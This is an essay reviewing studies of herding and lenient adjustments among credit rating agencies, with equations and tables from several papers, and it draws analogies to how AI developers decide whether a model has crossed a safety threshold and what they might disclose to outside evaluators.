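Güttler and Wahrenburg (2005), in *The adjustment of credit ratings of defaulted issuers*, studied how Moody's and S&P had rated 371 borrowers that defaulted between 1999 and 2003. Moody's gave lower ratings than S&P in every period they examined before default. They also found Granger causality in both directions, meaning that each agency's past rating changes helped to predict the other's next change, and concluded that information flowed between the agencies.

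This pattern could also arise without either agency influencing the other. Both seemed to spread a severe downgrade over several mild ones. Suppose a company's finances collapse in January, Moody's lowers its rating in February, April and June, and S&P does so in March, May and July. Each agency's cuts would help predict the other's, even if neither read the other's reports. Every company in the sample was heading for default, so both agencies had a lot of bad news to react to.

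Güttler's *Lead-lag relationships and rating convergence among credit rating agencies* compared how strongly Moody's and S&P followed each other's ratings of corporate borrowers from 1994 to 2005. Moody's changed its ratings more often after S&P had changed its own, and moved towards S&P's ratings more than S&P moved towards Moody's. Güttler treats this as tentative evidence that S&P was quicker, but S&P could have been quicker without influencing Moody's.

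Agencies' ratings of governments are linked too. *Leads and lags in sovereign credit ratings* (Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2010) compared five agencies. When one had recently upgraded a government, the others became much more likely to upgrade it and much less likely to downgrade it, and the reverse held after a downgrade. S&P's ratings depended least on those of the other agencies, while Moody's tended to be the first to upgrade. Japanese agencies generally lagged behind the larger ones, although they sometimes led Moody's on downgrades.

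Alsakka and ap Gwilym pooled many countries, which assumes that the agencies influence each other in much the same way everywhere. Chen, Matousek and colleagues (2019), in *Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?*, tested 35 countries separately. In simplified form, their equation for two agencies, X and Y, is

$$\Delta R_{Y,t}=\alpha_1\,\Delta R_{X,t-1}+\alpha_2\,\Delta R_{Y,t-1}+u_t$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change in a rating, $\alpha_1$ measures how much Y follows X's change from the previous month, and $\alpha_2$ controls for Y's tendency to continue or reverse its own earlier changes.

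When Chen and colleagues pooled the countries, every agency appeared to follow every other. Their tests of individual countries gave more mixed results. Of 150 estimates, 43 showed one agency significantly following another, when chance alone would produce about four. S&P led Moody's without following it in 11 countries, while Moody's led S&P without following it in only two. They found no leader in another 11 countries, but for ten of those they lacked results for at least one pair of agencies.

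The equation includes no economic news, so an agency that reacts faster to the same news looks like a leader even if the others aren't copying it. Chen and colleagues tried to identify deliberate copying by checking whether agencies followed each other more after June 2007, when the financial crisis brought them under scrutiny. Moody's and Fitch followed S&P more closely in several countries. But the crisis also produced far more bad news, which could have made all three agencies downgrade the same governments within a few months.

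The links may also depend on regulation. Alsakka, ap Gwilym and Vu (2016), in *Differences of opinion in sovereign credit signals during the European crisis*, found that disagreement with other agencies usually preceded a negative rating action. This connection weakened for Moody's and Fitch after the European Union introduced new rules for rating agencies. The rules may have made the two agencies more independent, but the debt crisis was also changing over the same period.

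### Which agency moved towards which

When the American housing market collapsed, thousands of similar securities went bad at about the same time. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2014), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, followed 9,242 tranches of subprime mortgage securities from June 2007 to July 2011. These securities pass homeowners' payments to investors, and the tranches are slices that absorb losses in a fixed order.

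Lugo and colleagues estimated how a rival's downgrade affected the rate at which an agency made its own first downgrade:

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta D(t)+\gamma x(t)}$$

The downgrade rate at time $t$ is $h(t)$, and $h_0(t)$ is the rate for a standard tranche. The indicator $D(t)$ changes from 0 to 1 on the day the rival agency downgrades the tranche, and $\beta$ measures the effect of that change. The term $x(t)$ covers the tranche's own condition each month, including its cushion against losses. For Moody's reaction to S&P, $\beta$ was 0.879, so a downgrade by S&P raised Moody's downgrade rate by 141% ($e^{0.879}\approx 2.41$).

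| Agency reacting | After a Moody's downgrade | After an S&P downgrade | After a Fitch downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +64% | – |

Moody's and S&P reacted much more to each other than to Fitch. Fitch reacted to Moody's more than Moody's reacted to Fitch, but Fitch and S&P affected each other about equally. Each row covers only tranches that the agency eventually downgraded, so the figures measure rivals' effect on when the agency downgraded, not on whether it did.

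Fitch also moved towards its rivals' ratings more than they moved towards Fitch's. Among tranches that Fitch had rated higher than Moody's before the crisis, the two agencies agreed four years later in about 29% of cases, after adjusting for the tranches' characteristics. When Moody's had started higher, they agreed in only 21%. Fitch and S&P agreed in 27% of cases when Fitch had started higher and 14% when S&P had. Ratings were falling almost everywhere, so agreement generally meant that the more generous agency had lowered its rating to match the stricter one's.

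Before the crisis, Moody's and S&P gave identical ratings to 75% of the tranches they both rated, but by July 2011 they agreed on only about 22% of those tranches. S&P had the higher rating on most of the rest. Two agencies can therefore rush to follow each other's downgrades and still disagree about how far to downgrade. AI developers that tighten their safeguards within weeks of each other may likewise disagree about how dangerous their models are.

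Fitch usually downgraded before Moody's and S&P, going first on 55% of the tranches it rated jointly with Moody's and 64% of those it rated with S&P. Lugo and colleagues considered whether Moody's and S&P only looked influential because they received bad news sooner, but in that case they should have downgraded first.

That argument doesn't rule out the possibility that Moody's and S&P reacted to the same mortgage data at about the same time because they used similar methods. Their ratings before the crisis fit this explanation, since each agreed with Fitch on only about 20% of tranches. But similar methods don't easily explain why Fitch lowered its ratings to its rivals' level more readily than they lowered theirs to Fitch's.

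### Reputation and private information

Lugo and colleagues explain the pattern by reputation, using a model by Mariano (2012) in which agencies may ignore their private information. An agency is more likely to follow a rival with a strong reputation, because it assumes the rival is better informed. It is also more likely to follow when there is little public agreement about the bond.

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. An agency's own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, suggests that a bond is safe. A rival whose evidence is right 80% of the time has already called the bond risky. If the bond was equally likely to be safe or risky at the outset, the odds that it is risky are now

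$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 1.7$$

or about 63%, so the agency does best to follow its rival. If the rival's evidence were right only 65% of the time, the chance that the bond is risky would be about 44%, and the agency should trust itself. It should also trust itself if the rival is right 80% of the time but public information had already made the bond 70% likely to be safe. An agency that also worries about being wrong alone will follow more often than these sums justify.

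However, a small agency does not always follow the large ones. *A Rating Agency for Europe* (2013) compares the three big agencies' ratings of 56 economies from 1999 to 2012 with those of Feri, a European agency. Feri was less prone to herding, and it downgraded European countries faster and more aggressively during the crisis. Chen and colleagues found no sign in government ratings that Fitch followed other agencies more than Moody's did, though they had expected this because Fitch had a weaker reputation.

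### When a pessimistic analyst takes over

To tell whether rating agencies are influencing each other or reacting to the same news, researchers need one agency to change its rating for a reason unrelated to the borrower. *Herding Behavior between Rating Agencies* (Rieber and Schechinger, 2019) uses the rotation of analysts. Some analysts are consistently more pessimistic than others, and when a pessimist takes over a company's file, the agency's rating tends to fall even if the company's finances haven't changed. If rivals then lower their ratings too, they are probably reacting to the first agency.

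Rieber and Schechinger estimated that, for American and European companies from 1995 to 2016, a one-notch change in one agency's ratings moved rivals' ratings by 0.4 notches in the same direction. At that rate, if a new analyst lowers an agency's ratings by half a notch on average, rivals' ratings of the same companies fall by a fifth of a notch. Agencies' ratings moved together roughly twice as strongly as this effect, so studies that treat all such movement as herding would exaggerate herding about twofold.

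The method assumes that agencies don't assign pessimistic analysts to companies that are about to get into trouble. If that assumption holds, the results are the best evidence here that organisations follow each other's judgements. The results also show that agencies copy the biases of each other's analysts, because a rival can't tell whether a downgrade reflects new evidence or a more pessimistic analyst.

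The cost to anyone who relies on several ratings can be worked out roughly. Suppose two agencies start with independent errors of the same typical size, and the second absorbs 0.4 of the first's error. The correlation between their final errors is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2}}\approx 0.37$$

and by the earlier formula for correlated judges, the two ratings are worth about 2 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.5 independent opinions. That is a real loss, but a second opinion still adds something.

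AI developers have no exact equivalent of analyst rotation. The closest might be a new leader for the team that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such changes are too few to support an estimate, but a rival's reaction to one could still be informative.

### Competition for customers

Agencies can also match each other's ratings to win business, even when their views of the risk haven't changed. A 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. Competition seems to have made the existing agencies' ratings less reliable, even though another agency should have meant more independent opinions.

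One way this can happen is rating shopping, in which an issuer gets provisional ratings from several agencies and pays only for the most generous. Another is catering, in which an agency relaxes its judgement to keep the customer. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish the two using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), pools of loans or bonds that banks divide into tranches. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the only cause, the tranches with a single rating should have performed worse, because the missing rating was probably one that the issuer had rejected.

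Griffin, Nickerson and Tang also examined the assumptions behind the published ratings. Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about how likely the loans were to default together, and even about the quality of the loans, yet they typically gave AAA ratings to exactly the same share of a CDO. When a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, agencies rated more of a CDO AAA than their own models supported. For example, if one agency's model supported a AAA rating for 65% of a CDO and its rival's supported 75%, the stricter agency might also approve 75%.

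Catering is a form of copying, since the stricter agency adopts its rival's result over its own. Investors paid extra for the second rating, although in these cases it added little independent confirmation. Catering differs from an information cascade, in which agencies copy others because that is their best guess about the truth, since an agency that caters knows that its own analysis supports a stricter rating.

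An agency can also lose business by being the first to deliver bad news. In *First-mover disadvantage*, Klusak, Kraemer and Vu studied 102 governments from 2000 to 2019, a period in which S&P usually downgraded first. Each one-notch downgrade by S&P raised by 2.4% the probability that the government would cancel its contract. An agency therefore has a reason to wait for a rival to go first, even if it already agrees with the downgrade. A developer could delay a threshold determination for the same reason, and would then look like a follower even though it had reached its conclusion independently.

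Rating agencies that investors pay don't have the same reason to please issuers as agencies that issuers pay. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* that investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings before issuer-paid agencies did. After American reforms between 2002 and 2006, that lead weakened and each group began to anticipate the other. Auditors of AI developers could face similar pressure to be lenient if the developers choose and pay them, as Illinois's law allows.

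### Comparing a judgement with the organisation's own model

The most useful test for AI comes from Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, who had data on 916 CDOs from a leading rating agency. The data included both the share of each CDO that the agency's main model would allow to be AAA and the share that the agency actually rated AAA. Griffin and Tang called the difference an adjustment:

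$$\text{adjustment}=\text{published AAA share}-\text{AAA share from the model}$$

In a 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the adjustments were positive and that the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth, the model's share averaged 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 points to reach 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added essentially nothing. The published shares therefore varied much less than the model's.

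An adjustment can be justified, because analysts may know something the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked several legitimate reasons, such as insurance and the experience of the CDO's manager, and found that they didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings worse. Downgrades are an imperfect measure of a rating's accuracy, since the agencies decide on them too.

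Even the model's output depended on a lenient standard. Before April 2007, 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own limit on default risk for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about $86 billion less in total.

Judgement can also lead to stricter ratings than a model would give. *Credit Rating Adjustments Prior to Default and Recovery Rates* (2015) reports that agencies' ratings became increasingly pessimistic, compared with a standard benchmark model, in the two years before borrowers defaulted. The benchmark was the researchers' model, not the agencies' own, but the result suggests that departures from a model don't always favour the customer.

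Griffin and Tang's method would work well for studying AI developers because it compares each organisation with itself. This is easier than comparing determinations across companies because it doesn't require two companies to have equally capable models or use the same tests.

### What a developer would have to disclose

To make the comparison possible, a developer would first have to write down a rule for turning test results into a threshold determination, and date it before testing began. It would then have to disclose:

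- all the results, including those from tests it later abandoned
- what the rule implied, and what the company finally decided
- its reasons for any difference
- when the people who decided learned of rivals' determinations, and any drafts from before then.

It could show the sensitive parts to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them.

Suppose a developer has a rule to strengthen its safeguards if a model at least doubles novices' scores in a trial. A model multiplies scores by 2.3, but the developer decides against stronger safeguards. One such decision could have a good explanation. If the developer repeatedly overrode its rule, but only after rivals had released similar models with weak safeguards, the likely cause would be copying or competitive pressure. Drafts and stated reasons might show which. If it overrode the rule whatever its rivals did, its own wish to release its models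 would be a better explanation.

Public evidence supports one rough comparison of this kind. Claude Opus 4 scored below Anthropic's cutoff in a biological planning trial, but Anthropic strengthened its protections anyway. This adjustment was towards caution, the opposite of what Griffin and Tang found for most CDOs, and Anthropic made it before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had announced a similar step. One case can't show how Anthropic usually decides, and the company has published too little analysis to extend the comparison to most of its other thresholds.

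A developer that expects this comparison could avoid visible adjustments by choosing a lenient rule or easy tests from the start. The rating agency's loose default standard had a similar effect, and banks' models also became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. Griffin and Tang partly addressed this problem by building a simple simulation of their own. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's model, which suggested that the model was fairly standard, but the correlation between the model and the published AAA shares was only 0.49. An AI evaluator could likewise check whether a developer had made its tests too easy by rerunning a sample of them and adding a few of its own.

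The comparison with rating agencies is limited because an agency judges another party's bond, even when the issuer pays for the rating, while a developer judges its own product. The developer can't lose rating business to a more lenient agency, but it bears the full burden of a strict judgement itself, so it may well be more tempted to be lenient.

Developers also make only a few determinations a year, while Griffin and Tang's data cover 916 CDOs. Their judgements are much harder to score, because thousands of mortgage securities failed within a few years but very few AI catastrophes have occurred. Researchers could instead use lesser outcomes, such as security incidents, successful attempts to get past safeguards, and outside tests that find abilities the developer missed. These would reveal some determinations that were too lenient, but seldom one that was too strict, because when no harm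 follows, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented it or were never needed.
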